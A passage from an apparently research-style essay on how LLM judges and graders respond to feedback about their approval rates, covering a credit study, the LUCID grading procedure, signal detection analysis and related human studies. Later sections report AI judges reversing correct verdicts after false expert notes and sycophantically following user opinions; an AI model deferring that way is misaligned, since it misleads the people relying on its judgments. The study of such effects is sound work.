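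As with people, the judges that improved most had started badly. But Mistral Large and DeepSeek-v3.2 also started near zero in the court study, and neither improved significantly when given the court's weights.

People often improve by applying a policy more consistently, which accounted for much of the benefit of validity feedback in Youmans and Stone's experiment. The credit models had little room to improve this way because their verdicts were already highly predictable from the cues, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.94. For a judge who approves half of all cases, this corresponds to an R_s of roughly 0.85 to 0.90, if the underlying scores follow a normal distribution. Human judges averaged 0.80.

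Because the credit models' matching was near zero, more consistency would not have made them more accurate. Only a change in their weights could have done that.

### Verdicts can improve while weights get worse

The close link between weights and accuracy in the court study does not hold everywhere. *JudgeProfile* used the same cosine to test prompts for LLM judges that choose the better of two answers. For each judge and dataset, a rubric named the six attributes that mattered most to the target. On the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the rubric made verdicts more accurate but moved the weights further from the target. On all four judges, the original verdicts on single attributes predicted the overall verdict less well with the rubric.

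Such a rubric leaves the exact weights to the judge, as the words "strong" and "weak" do. A formula outside the model, which set the weights and combined the verdicts on the same six attributes, was more accurate than the rubric for three judges and only 0.07 percentage points less accurate for the fourth.

Larger models may respond more proportionately to guidance. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), researchers told models how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer a patient unnecessarily, then inferred from the models' decisions what ratio they had applied. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio even with minimal reasoning, while GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed when they ran without reasoning. The instruction concerned a threshold, as Grok's 70% did, but it described how bad each error is relative to the other instead of the share of cases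 that should get a yes.

Four of the five models in the credit study are small or fast versions, and GPT-5.4 was tested only in the court study. Weller and Barkett's credit results are therefore weak evidence of how a stronger model would respond to the same feedback, especially if it had accurate descriptions of the applicants.

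## Telling an LLM grader how strict it is

The credit study did not establish which part of the feedback caused Grok's collapse. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) tested the parts of a similar message separately. They told a language model that grades steps of mathematical reasoning how strict it had been overall, which kinds of steps it had been strict on, and in which part of a solution. They also counted how many faulty steps it caught, which a rate gap does not measure.

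### Diagnosis, re-grading and two checks

The main data come from PRM800K, a collection of solutions to mathematics problems in which people labelled every step. The grader classifies each step as sound or unsound. In the main test set of 1,000 steps, 916 are sound. The other 84 include both steps that the labellers marked as neutral and steps they marked as incorrect. The grader is GPT-5.4-mini, although the paper mostly calls it GPT-5-mini. The credit study also used this model.

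The procedure, LUCID, has four stages:

1. **Diagnosis.** Experts label a sample of steps. The software calculates the rate gap in "sound" verdicts for all steps together and for each of six kinds, such as computation and verification. It also correlates the grader's errors with the position of the step in the solution.
2. **Check before.** The procedure continues only if the overall gap is larger than 2 percentage points and larger than twice its standard error.
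3. **Re-grading.** The software puts the figures into a fixed text template and adds the text to the grading instructions. The grader then reads and grades a separate set of steps again.
4. **Check after.** The grader also re-grades a fresh batch of 100 to 500 expert-labelled steps. If the gap on this batch has not shrunk, the software goes back to the old grades.

The message begins, "You predict 83.1% of steps correct, but the true rate is 91.3%". It adds that the grader under-rates computation steps by 14.8 points and verification steps by 14.5, and is harsher on later steps. It ends with a request to judge late computation and verification steps less conservatively, and it never explains what makes a step unsound.

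After one round with this message, the rate gap on the test set shrank from −7.8 to −0.9 points, and accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%. The grader wrongly flagged 76 sound steps, down from 144. It caught 17 of the 84 unsound steps, one fewer than before.

The overall gap of 0.9 points understates the grader's error, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The grader still called computation, verification and inference steps sound at rates 3.0 to 6.2 points below the true ones. Its rate for the other steps must therefore have been about 4 points too high, though it had been almost exactly right before the feedback.

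### Which part of the message mattered

Murugaboopathy and colleagues gave the grader different parts of the message, with four runs for each version.

| Message | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Overall rates only | 85.3% |
| Gaps for each kind of step only | 84.4% |
| Trend by position only | 81.3% |
| All three parts | 84.1% |

The overall rates alone did as well as the full profile, even though a similar figure preceded Grok's collapse in the credit study. Their 1.2-point lead could be due to chance.

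The wording made no detectable difference either. A detailed version with exact figures for each kind of step reached 86.2%, and a minimal version with the overall rates and the worst gaps reached 85.7%. A concise version reached 85.6%. It contained no figures, only instructions to raise ratings for computation and verification steps and to be less conservative about later steps.

If a message without figures works as well as one with them, the grader may not be using the figures and may just become more lenient by a fixed amount that happened to suit this test. One result is evidence against this. Murugaboopathy and colleagues randomly flipped 10% of the expert labels before the diagnosis, which lowers the apparent share of sound steps from about 91% to about 83%. The grader had already been reporting roughly that share, so the message would have stated little or no overall gap. The true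 gap then shrank by only 1.2 points, compared with 5.9 points with clean labels.

Another model, GLM-5.2, received the message written for GPT-5.4-mini, which put the gap at 8.2 points. GLM-5.2 had been only 1.4 points too strict, and it ended up 2.3 points too lenient. Its accuracy still rose, from 84.4% to 87.5%, because most steps are sound, so a more lenient grader is right more often. But it caught 10 unsound steps instead of 13, according to the reported scores.

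### Threshold or discrimination

To test whether the feedback had improved discrimination, Murugaboopathy and colleagues drew a balanced subset of the 84 unsound steps and 84 sound ones. Accuracy on it rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%, and they conclude that the feedback changes the threshold but not discrimination.

This subset is a weak test because the change from 57.1% to 58.3% is a difference of only two steps. The scores also imply that the grader had wrongly flagged only 6 of the 84 sound steps before the feedback, when its rate on the full set would predict 13, so it had unusually little room to improve.

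The paper contains better evidence. Accuracy, rate gap and the score for detecting unsound steps together determine how many sound and unsound steps the grader flagged. The table gives these counts for three test sets. The second set uses steps from problems that the diagnosis did not cover, and ProcessBench is a separate collection of 16,548 steps.

| Test set | Unsound steps caught | Sound steps wrongly flagged | d′ |
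|---|---|---|---|
| Main set, before | 18 of 84 (21%) | 144 of 916 (16%) | 0.21 |
| Main set, after | 17 of 84 (20%) | 76 of 916 (8%) | 0.55 |
| New problems, before | 15 of 95 (16%) | 140 of 905 (15%) | 0.01 |
| New problems, after | 6 of 95 (6%) | 78 of 905 (9%) | −0.16 |
| ProcessBench, before | about 1,690 of 2,150 (78%) | about 2,610 of 14,400 (18%) | 1.70 |
| ProcessBench, after | about 1,390 of 2,150 (65%) | about 1,460 of 14,400 (10%) | 1.65 |

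On the main set, the grader seems to have become better at telling sound steps from unsound ones, because it dropped almost half of its wrong flags and hardly any of its correct ones. On the new problems, it seems to have become worse at this. Both sets contain so few unsound steps that both changes could be due to chance.

On ProcessBench, which is large enough to give a clear result, the grader flagged fewer sound steps and fewer flawed ones, and d′ hardly changed. With "sound" as the yes answer, the threshold c fell from −0.06 to −0.45. Signal detection theory predicts this pattern when a judge becomes more lenient and nothing else changes.

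The table also shows that GPT-5.4-mini could barely grade PRM800K. On the new problems, it flagged unsound steps no more often than sound ones. This may be partly because the researchers counted neutral steps as unsound, so a grader that accepts a harmless step is then marked as missing an error.

### Changing verdicts without rereading the step

If the feedback only makes the grader more lenient, a few lines of code could do the same without calling the model again. Murugaboopathy and colleagues compared LUCID with several such methods on the main test set. One raised the overall share of "sound" verdicts to the true rate, and another randomly changed verdicts within each kind of step to remove that kind's gap. The counts for the random method are averages over 20 runs.

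| Method | Unsound steps caught (of 84) | Sound steps wrongly flagged (of 916) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18 | 144 | 79.0% |
| LUCID | 17 | 76 | 85.7% |
| Matching the overall rate | 7 | 77 | 84.6% |
| Random changes by kind of step | 5 | 54 | 86.7% |
| Always "sound" | 0 | 0 | 91.6% |

Both mechanical methods close the gap and come close to or exceed LUCID's accuracy. But they also discard more than half of the grader's correct flags, because they cannot distinguish correct flags from wrong ones. LUCID keeps nearly all of the correct flags, which Murugaboopathy and colleagues regard as its main advantage.

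The advantage did not carry over to the new problems, where feedback based on 1,000 labelled steps cut the grader's flags from 155 to 84. The grader kept 6 correct flags, while removing flags at random would have left about 8. With feedback based on a smaller sample, it kept 12 correct flags. Rereading can therefore help a grader choose which flags to drop only if it can recognise a faulty step.

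Accuracy is a poor measure in all of these comparisons because most of the steps are sound. Three methods that learned from the expert labels, including a logistic regression, reached 91.6% accuracy by calling every step sound, so they missed all 84 unsound ones. Murugaboopathy and colleagues also trained small models to find unsound steps. One with two billion parameters caught 50 of the 84, but its accuracy was only 66.2% because it wrongly flagged 304 sound steps.

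### Labelled examples that made the grader worse

A prompt can also show the grader similar steps with their correct labels, instead of describing its errors. For each of 9,000 steps, Murugaboopathy and colleagues retrieved the five most similar steps from a pool of 1,000 labelled ones and put them in the prompt. The grader's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. It called only 56.5% of the steps sound, although about 93% of the steps in the pool were labelled sound.

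Most of the damage came from replacing all earlier steps of the solution in the prompt with examples. Restoring those steps raised accuracy to 69.9%. The remaining loss of 6.7 points came from the examples, which resembled the step being graded in notation but usually belonged to other problems. Taking examples from the same problem where possible raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, because the pool rarely held more than one or two such examples.

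Labelled examples may still help with grading despite this failure. On a sample of ProcessBench, ten examples raised accuracy from 82.8% to 84.0%, while LUCID's message raised it to 87.9%. Adding five examples to the message did not raise accuracy further.

These results also confirm that the grader could barely tell sound steps from unsound ones on PRM800K. Without examples, it called 82.5% of the 9,000 steps sound. If it had picked that many steps at random, it would have been right 76.8% of the time, slightly more often than it was.

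### Where the feedback failed

The same message can raise a grader's accuracy on one group of cases and lower it on another. ProcessBench combines problems from four sources. Accuracy rose by 10.7 points on the source where the grader had done worst, but fell from 94.6% to 92.4% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems.

The paper's largest gain is on Mind2Web, a collection of actions on websites. The grader's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 97.4%, and its rate gap shrank from 89.2 to 2.6 points. Both before and after, accuracy and gap add up to exactly 100%, which can only happen if every error was a sound step that the grader flagged. The set therefore probably contains no unsound steps, in which case a grader that labeled every step sound would have scored 100%.

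If the labelled sample had the same make-up, the message told the grader that about 100% of the actions were right, which reveals almost every answer. On EntailmentBank, a set of science explanations, accuracy rose from 94.2% to 96.6%, but the figures also add up to 100% before and after. Neither result shows that the feedback helped the grader find errors.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues also built a balanced version of the Mind2Web test, in which half the actions were sound. Without feedback, the grader's rate gap was only 0.4 points, but its verdicts were right 50.8% of the time. With feedback, the gap grew to 38.6 points. The grader still made 195 errors in 500 verdicts, 194 of them in the same direction. If that direction was leniency, as the other results suggest, the grader now called almost 89% of the actions sound.

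Accuracy on this set nevertheless rose to 61.0%. The grader started near chance, so a shift in threshold alone can hardly explain the gain. The message may also have contained useful information about web actions. But a user who looked only at accuracy would have missed a severe overcorrection.

LUCID's rules would have prevented this, because the check before re-grading skips graders with such a small gap. The check after re-grading caught another failure on ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles. Feedback left the gap at 4.8 points and slightly lowered accuracy, so the rule restored the old grades.

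However, the check afterwards measures only the size of the gap, so a model that gives every applicant the same answer can pass it. The bank's model has a gap of −32 points. If feedback made it approve everybody, the gap would be +30 points, and the rule would keep the new verdicts. Grok's collapse would also have passed the check on the full credit dataset. A safer rule would also require the model to reject bad applicants more often than good ones.

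### Leniency from unrelated text

A grader can become more lenient without any feedback about its strictness. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) studied three open-weight models that check whole solutions from ProcessBench. In one condition, the solution to be judged came after an exchange in which the same model had audited and then repaired a different solution. In the comparison condition, it came after an exchange of the same length about a task that was not an audit. The request to judge the new solution was identical in both conditions, character for character.

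The earlier audit reduced wrong flags on correct solutions in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 points. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested the models on 929 faulty solutions, with the audit and with no earlier exchange, to find out whether they had become better at telling correct solutions from faulty ones. The threshold became more lenient in all 15 combinations, and the change remained statistically significant in 13 after they corrected for the number of tests. The change in d′, which measures the ability to tell the two kinds of solution apart, was not significant in any combination.

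That does not prove that discrimination stayed the same. Thirteen of the 15 estimates of d′ rose, and the design could detect a change in d′ only if it was twice as large as a detectable change in the threshold. When two of the models could reason before answering, the threshold still moved, but the changes in d′ were almost exactly zero.

The shift happened to raise the average of the models' accuracy on correct and on faulty solutions in all 15 combinations, but this gain disappeared when the models could reason first. One author examined 50 of the wrong flags that one model produced without any earlier exchange and found 41 plainly mistaken.

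The direction of the effect is hard to predict. Ministral-3-14B became a further 4 to 6 points more lenient when the earlier audit had found and repaired a real error, although one might expect finding an error to make a model look for more. The earlier audit had a clear effect on one of the other models, but an explicit instruction to be lenient did not. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had also excluded two models for not responding to instructions about strictness, and one of these flagged slightly more correct solutions after the audit.

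For LUCID, this means that some of the new leniency might come from having extra text about grading in the prompt, regardless of its content. Its ablations include no neutral text of the same length. The closest test is the run with flipped labels, where the small shift suggests that most of the effect depends on the message's content. For the bank, it means that adding a worked example or an old case to the prompt may change the approval rate, so the bank should remeasure the rate after every prompt change.

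### The same division in people

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found a similar division in an experiment with 84 students who knew little about art. The students saw 100 slides of artworks and stated the probability that each came from the later of two periods. They then spent about 45 minutes in one of three groups before judging another 100 slides:

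- The **performance feedback** group received a graph comparing their stated probabilities with how often they had been right, along with personal advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities.
- The **task feedback** group heard a lecture on the features of each period. (Stone and Opel call this environmental feedback.)
- The **control** group received no feedback.

The table shows the results for the harder half of the slides. Overconfidence is the average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, and a higher discrimination score is better.

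| Group | Overconfidence, before → after | Discrimination score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
| Task feedback | 17.6 → 18.4 points | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| Control | 18.8 → 16.8 points | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |

Students who got feedback on their own performance became less overconfident but no better at dating art. Other students heard a lecture about art, which helped them date it more accurately but left them just as overconfident. On the easier slides, the lecture raised overconfidence from 4 to 11 points. Stone and Opel suggest that it presented the features used to date art as more reliable than they were, so students overestimated how much they had learned.

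The results for the easier slides were less clear. The control group's discrimination improved there too, and overconfidence did not fall significantly more after performance feedback than it did in the control group. A probability scale also differs from a yes-or-no verdict, because a student can become less confident without changing any answers. But in both experiments, information about past performance changed how the judge turned evidence into a response without improving the evidence.

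This also qualifies the finding by Balzer and colleagues that information about a judge's accuracy added nothing to the cue validities. Stone and Opel point out that Balzer's team did not ask people how certain they were, so the experiments could not detect the kind of improvement that performance feedback brings.

Research on misinformation has run into the same measurement problem. In the browser game *Bad News*, players spread misinformation to learn its common techniques. Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of this game and a similar one. Where the true and false items were comparable, players had not become better at telling them apart, and they rated all news as more false.

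In one of the exceptions, a study in India, discrimination improved clearly. All participants saw one set of headlines before the game and a second set after it, so the second set may simply have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, varied which set came first, and found no significant change in discrimination.

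Their overview of earlier work includes an experiment with 2,558 people that compared the game alone with the game plus feedback exercises. The game alone shifted ratings towards "false" by 0.35 standard deviations. With the exercises, the shift was 0.16, and discrimination improved very slightly, by 0.06.

Researchers still disagree about these games. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos did help people tell true from false, without making them more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes this as a reply from the method's proponents. Their sample is much larger, but size does not correct for a flaw such as easier headlines in the second test. Both sides agree that lower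 belief in false headlines proves little without the ratings of true ones.

### Which faults a message about strictness can repair

A message about its approval rate suits the bank's model, which separates good loans from bad ones well but sets its threshold too high. The second model, tested on the same loans, separates them poorly but has no rate gap, so there would be nothing to tell it about its approval rate.

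Even when a grader discriminates well, closing the gap makes it miss more errors. On ProcessBench, the feedback removed about 1,160 wrong flags and about 300 correct ones, or about one more missed error for every four wrong flags removed. That is worthwhile if each flag sends a person to recheck a step that is usually fine, but not if a missed error ends up in a medical calculation.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues write that they cannot yet tell a strict grader from an unskilled one before re-grading. They could largely do so from the labelled sample used in the diagnosis, which shows how often the grader flags sound and unsound steps. On ProcessBench, the grader flagged 18% of sound steps and 78% of unsound ones, so it could distinguish them well enough for a change of threshold to help. On the new problems from PRM800K, it flagged 15% of sound steps and 16% of unsound ones. The 16% figure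 is based on 95 steps and has a standard error of about 4 points, which is precise enough to show that the grader lacked the skill to tell them apart.

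## Why one overall figure can turn into one constant answer

Telling a model "you approve 38% of applicants, and the true rate is 70%" gives it a reason to approve more applicants, but not all of them. Yet Grok approved 99.5% of applicants after Weller and Barkett gave it feedback that included such a figure. When Murugaboopathy and colleagues gave their grader a similar message, its rate moved close to the right one.

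A collapse like Grok's has four plausible explanations. The model may move its threshold in the right direction but much too far. It may choose the answer that is right most often. It may be unable to match an overall rate when it sees cases one at a time. Or it may treat the figure as a hint about the answer its user expects. Several of these explanations may be true at once, but they make different predictions, so experiments can tell them apart.

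### Moving the threshold too far

Suppose that the evidence for approval follows a normal distribution across applicants, and that the model approves everyone above a threshold. Grok separated good loans from bad ones so poorly that a single distribution can stand for both groups. To raise the approval rate from p₁ to p₂, the threshold then has to fall by

shift = z(p₂) − z(p₁),

measured in standard deviations. Going from 37.5% to 70% requires a shift of 0.524 − (−0.319), or 0.84. Reaching 99.5% takes 2.576 − (−0.319), or 2.89, which is about 3.4 times as much.

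This calculation is an illustration, because nobody observed Grok's evidence, only its verdicts. Grok still rejected just three of 600 loans, so chance alone could put the multiple anywhere between about 3 and 4. The multiple also depends on the assumed distribution, and would be 4.3 with a logistic distribution, which has more extreme cases than a normal one. The 70% is the share of good loans in the full dataset, whereas half of the loans in the tested subset were good. Reaching 50% would have required a shift of only 0.32, so by that standard Grok moved about nine times as far as needed.

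A model can easily overshoot because the message gives the gap in percentage points, while the threshold applies to evidence. The effect of a given shift on the approval rate depends on how many applicants lie near the threshold. Lowering the threshold by 0.25 standard deviations raises a 50% approval rate to 60%, but a 90% rate to only 94%. A model given one application has no information about how many others lie near its threshold, so it cannot calculate the right shift.

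A graded response to different figures would support this explanation. If Grok always moved its threshold 3.4 times too far, it would respond to other stated rates as follows:

| Stated true rate | Predicted approval rate |
|---|---|
| 45% | 63% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 60% | 95% |
| 70% | 99.5% |

A model that switches to "approve" whenever it is told that it is too strict would approve nearly everyone at all four figures. A second test would use the model's ratings from before the feedback. If only the threshold moved, the few applicants it still rejects should be the ones it rated lowest. Weller and Barkett used only the historical rate of 70% and do not report which three loans Grok rejected, so we cannot tell from their results whether Grok moved its threshold or switched to a constant answer.

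### When a constant answer is the most accurate one

Giving everyone the same verdict can also be the best available policy. A judge who wants as many correct verdicts as possible should approve whenever repayment is more likely than default. If the judge knows that 70% of applicants are good, the odds of repayment before reading an application are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, so the judge should reject only if the application is at least 2.3 times as typical of bad applicants as of good ones.

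In signal detection theory, with two normal distributions of equal spread, this rule puts the threshold at

c = −ln(0.7/0.3) / d′ = −0.847 / d′.

As discrimination (d′) falls, the threshold moves further and further down, because fewer applications contain enough evidence to outweigh the base rate. The share of yes verdicts is

share = 0.7·Φ(d′/2 − c) + 0.3·Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ converts a position on the normal distribution into the share of cases below it. The table compares this judge with one who sets the threshold so that exactly 70% of verdicts are yes.

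| d′ | Yes verdicts when maximising accuracy | Accuracy when maximising | Accuracy when matching the 70% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 86.1% | 85.9% |
| 1 | 83% | 74.7% | 73.1% |
| 0.3 | 99.8% | 70.0% | 62.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 70.0% | 58.0% |

When a judge has good discrimination, maximising accuracy and approving 70% of applicants lead to almost the same policy. But at a d′ of 0.3, a judge who maximises accuracy approves 998 of every 1,000 applicants, and keeping the approval rate at 70% would lower accuracy by 7.5 points.

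Statistical classifiers behave like the maximising judge. Murugaboopathy and colleagues trained small classifiers on simple features of reasoning steps, such as their type, position and length. Even the one trained on expert labels for all of the roughly 595,000 steps classified every step as sound when it had to give a yes-or-no verdict. About 92% of the steps were sound, and no combination of these features brought the probability that a step was sound below one half.

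People often guess each outcome about as often as it occurs, instead of always guessing the most likely one. *Explaining Human Choice Probabilities with Simple Vector Representations* (2025) describes an experiment by Koehler and James (2009), who told participants that a computerised urn held 30 green and 10 red marbles. Most participants guessed the colours in roughly those proportions, although always guessing green would have been right more often. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, includes a similar problem. Respondents predict the top card of a deck after each of ten shuffles, imagining a $100 reward for each correct prediction. The deck has seven cards marked 1 and three marked 2. Answering "1" every time earns $700 on average, while answering "1" seven times and "2" three times earns $580.

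Grok's collapse is consistent with the maximising policy. Its approval rates for good and bad loans before the feedback give a d′ of about −0.06, so it could barely tell them apart. For a judge like that, approving everyone would have been the most accurate policy on the full dataset. But to approve everyone for that reason, Grok would have needed to know that its evidence was worthless. The feedback may have given it some reason to think so, because it listed errors in Grok's weights, but it did not include a measure of how well Grok told good loans from bad.

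The grader called 90.7% of the steps sound, close to the 91.3% in the message. It seems to have matched that rate, as people do. The most accurate policy was to call every step sound, because the grader's d′ was about 0.21 and about 92% of the steps were sound. That put the best threshold about 11 standard deviations below the midpoint.

An experimenter could test whether a model maximises accuracy by stating the same 70% base rate for easy and hard cases. If it does, its share of yes verdicts should stay near 73% where its d′ is about 2 and approach 100% where d′ is near zero. Changing the costs would be a clearer test. If a default costs three times as much as a lost customer, and the prompt includes this, the model should approve only applicants with more than a 75% chance of repaying. A model that cannot tell who will repay should then reject everyone, so if it still approves everyone,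 it is not minimising the cost of its errors.

### A rate describes a set, but each call contains one case

An approval rate describes many verdicts together, but a model that judges each applicant in a separate call has no access to its other verdicts. It could reach a 70% rate by approving each applicant with a probability of 70%, or by approving only the best 70%. The second method requires information about the other applicants. Without it, the model can infer that an ordinary applicant is probably in the best 70%, and then approve every ordinary applicant.

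Several experiments have tested whether models can produce a stated proportion at random. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that models can describe a target probability, but their own coin flips are strongly biased. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters with a stated probability, ranging from 1% to 99%, with each choice in a fresh conversation. Without a random number generator, no model reliably produced the stated probabilities, even when shown a record of its previous choices. Access to a generator greatly improved the results.

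Foster also ran a strategic game that shows how a correct overall rate can hide constant answers. In one version, the model Gemma 4 chose the option listed first in the prompt every time, across 1,440 replies. Each option still received half of the choices because Foster had listed each one first in half of the prompts. The same effect could mislead a bank if its model approved all applications in one format and rejected all those in another.

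The largest of these tests, in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026), covered 11 models and 15 probability distributions, including a yes-or-no draw with a 70% chance of yes. Models had to produce 1,000 values, either in separate calls or in a single response. With separate calls, ten of the 11 models failed on every distribution. With a single response, the median model passed on 7% of the distributions and the best on 40%. A model that said yes in 74% of 1,000 draws instead of 70% would fail, so a model could fail without giving a constant answer.

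The same problem appears when the rate applies to meaningful text. Zhao and colleagues asked models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions in separate calls and to place the correct answer at random among positions A to D, but the models strongly favoured certain positions.

Putting many cases in one response improves the overall proportion but can make a verdict depend on its position. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) confirmed an earlier finding that such batches come closer to the target distribution than separate calls, but that successive values depend on each other. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found sequences that repeated every ten values, and found that the first value of a batch does not follow the target distribution. This is a problem for separate calls, because each verdict is then the first and only value of its batch. If the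 bank submitted 100 applications together, its model might approve about 70, but some verdicts could depend on an applicant's place in the list.

Some models may also exaggerate the rate. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that, in a gambling task, all the tested models treated high probabilities as even higher and low ones as even lower, more than people did. Two also chose almost deterministically. Given a 70% chance of repayment, a model that does both would approve the loan every time.

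These experiments mostly concern random draws, whereas the bank wants a threshold. A model can apply a threshold in separate calls if it reacts to differences between cases. The grader shows this is possible. Murugaboopathy and colleagues ran it at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token, so random variation can hardly explain its 90.7%.

The lack of coordination is therefore not enough to explain Grok's collapse. Before the feedback, the facts of an application predicted Grok's verdicts very well (AUC 0.939), so Grok was distinguishing between applicants. Something else must have made the differences between applicants stop affecting its verdicts.

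Two changes to the experiment would show how much the separate calls contributed to the collapse to one answer. One is to put 100 applications in a single prompt with the same message and see whether the approval rate falls from nearly 100% towards 70%. The other is to keep the calls separate but add each applicant's rank, such as "you rated this applicant higher than 15% of the others". If the collapse happened because the model couldn't compare applicants, it should now reject roughly the lowest 30%.

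### Reading the figure as a hint

A model can also infer from a figure what its user wants. "The true rate is 70%" describes a group of applicants, but in a message that criticises the model for being too strict, it also implies that the user expects more approvals. Because every call contains the same message, a model that takes it as a hint about the current applicant will apply that hint to every applicant.

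Laubrock measured how strongly models respond to a stated base rate. Six open-weight models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI, both before and after post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The prompt said that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. For an ideal observer, this difference shifts the log-odds of "AI" (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "human") by the same amount for every text:

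ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 = 2.77.

| | Average shift in log-odds | Relative to the ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 0.18 to 1.40 | 6% to 51% |
| Five post-trained models | 3.67 to 10.93 | 1.3 to 3.9 times |
| OLMo 3 Think after post-training | 1.21 | 44% |

When the stated share is 80%, a text that could equally well be human or AI should get a probability of 80% for "AI". Suppose that half of each model's shift occurs as the stated share rises from 50% to 80%, as it does for the ideal observer. Among the five post-trained models that overreacted, the one with the smallest shift would then give this text 86%, and the one with the largest would give it 99.6%. The model with the largest shift would say "AI" to almost any text that was not clearly human.

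Part of this difference may arise because post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general. Laubrock therefore also measured each shift in standard deviations of the model's answers across texts of the same class. Base models moved by 0.9 to 3.3 standard deviations and post-trained models by 2.0 to 5.3. This relative shift still grew with post-training in five of the six families, but by less than the raw shift did.

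The post-trained models seem to have treated the stated share as a hint rather than simply changing their threshold. Their shift differed considerably from text to text, whereas in the base models it was nearly the same for all texts, as it should be for an ideal observer. The size of the shift also depended on wording. When the sentence named the share of human texts first, the shift of one post-trained model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 10.65 to 5.61, although the information was identical. Laubrock reran only three of the six families with this wording. Among them, the other overreacting model, OLMo 2, changed less, from 5.39 to 4.37.

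Laubrock's models also show that a model can give a constant answer without any feedback. With no base rate in the prompt, they gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions. They also judged authorship poorly, with a d′ near or below zero in many conditions. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters and did not include Grok, so the similarity between the multiples of 1.3 to 3.9 and Grok's 3.4 may be a coincidence.

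Criticism may have a stronger effect than neutral information. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models such as Gemma 3 and GPT-4o which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then showed the model an invented adviser's answer and accuracy, and let the model answer again.

Suppose a model is 75% confident in its answer and the adviser is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should rise to 87.5% if the adviser agrees and fall to about 56% if the adviser disagrees. Even an ideal observer changes its confidence more after disagreement in this example, but it keeps its original answer. Kumaran and colleagues divided each model's actual change in confidence by the change expected under Bayes' rule, and found that models gave far too much weight to opposing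 advice compared with supporting advice.

The feedback to Grok works like opposing advice for every applicant it would reject and like supporting advice for every applicant it would approve. If Grok gives opposing advice too much weight, it changes many rejections to approvals and keeps its existing approvals, which pushes the approval rate towards 100%.

A second result from the same experiment suggests that separate calls make this worse. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the prompt showed its first answer, and in 32.5% when the prompt hid it. A model that judges each applicant in a new call, with only a summary of its past policy, also has no earlier verdict on that applicant in its prompt.

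Hints can even override evidence that a model has gathered itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied four models that could run code and inspect files to judge whether an AI agent had completed a task. In one condition, the prompt contained a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the model's. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a model had got right without it.

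In 67% to 75% of these reversals, the two Claude judges collected the evidence, stated the correct conclusion in their own words and then followed the note. An assertion that there was an error influenced the main judge much more than a request to check for one, and "definitely" influenced it more than "might". A note with a named source but no assertion had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length. "The true rate is 70%" is an unhedged assertion, so it has two of the properties that made these notes effective.

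Brown and colleagues also found that, on four of the five datasets, false hints of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false hints of success did. This asymmetry cannot explain Grok's collapse, because Grok moved towards approval, but it does suggest that telling a model it is too lenient could be at least as risky as telling it that it is too strict. However, each hint was about one case, whereas an approval rate does not describe any single applicant. The judges followed explicit hints, which does not prove that a model will treat a rate as one.

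The bank could test this by giving the model the same figure in two prompts, one neutral ("70% of the applicants in this sample repaid") and one critical ("you approve too few, because the true rate is 70%"). A model that uses the figure only as a base rate should respond the same way to both. If only the criticism makes the model approve everyone, it is treating the figure as a hint.

Clear-cut cases would provide further evidence, because a hint can reverse even firm verdicts, whereas a moderate change of threshold affects only borderline applicants. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) asked ten models for moral verdicts and then had a user express the opposite opinion. The user's opinion raised the share of reversed verdicts by about 40 percentage points more when the model's own answers had been divided than when they had all agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the increase was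 about 92 points on divided cases, of which there were only ten, and 17.5 points on cases where all 21 of its earlier answers had agreed. But unanimous cases were so common that they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

A shift as large as 2.89 standard deviations would also reverse many firm verdicts, so the bank should run this test with a message that asks for only a small change. If a request to go from 38% to 45% reverses verdicts on applicants whom the model had consistently rated near zero, a moderate change of threshold does not explain the reversals.

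### Why one model collapsed and another did not

The table uses the same normal distribution as the earlier illustration to convert rates into shifts.

| | Grok on loans | GPT-5.4-mini on reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of yes verdicts before | 37.5% | 83.8% |
| True rate stated in the message | 70% | 91.3% |
| Share of yes verdicts after | 99.5% | 90.7% |
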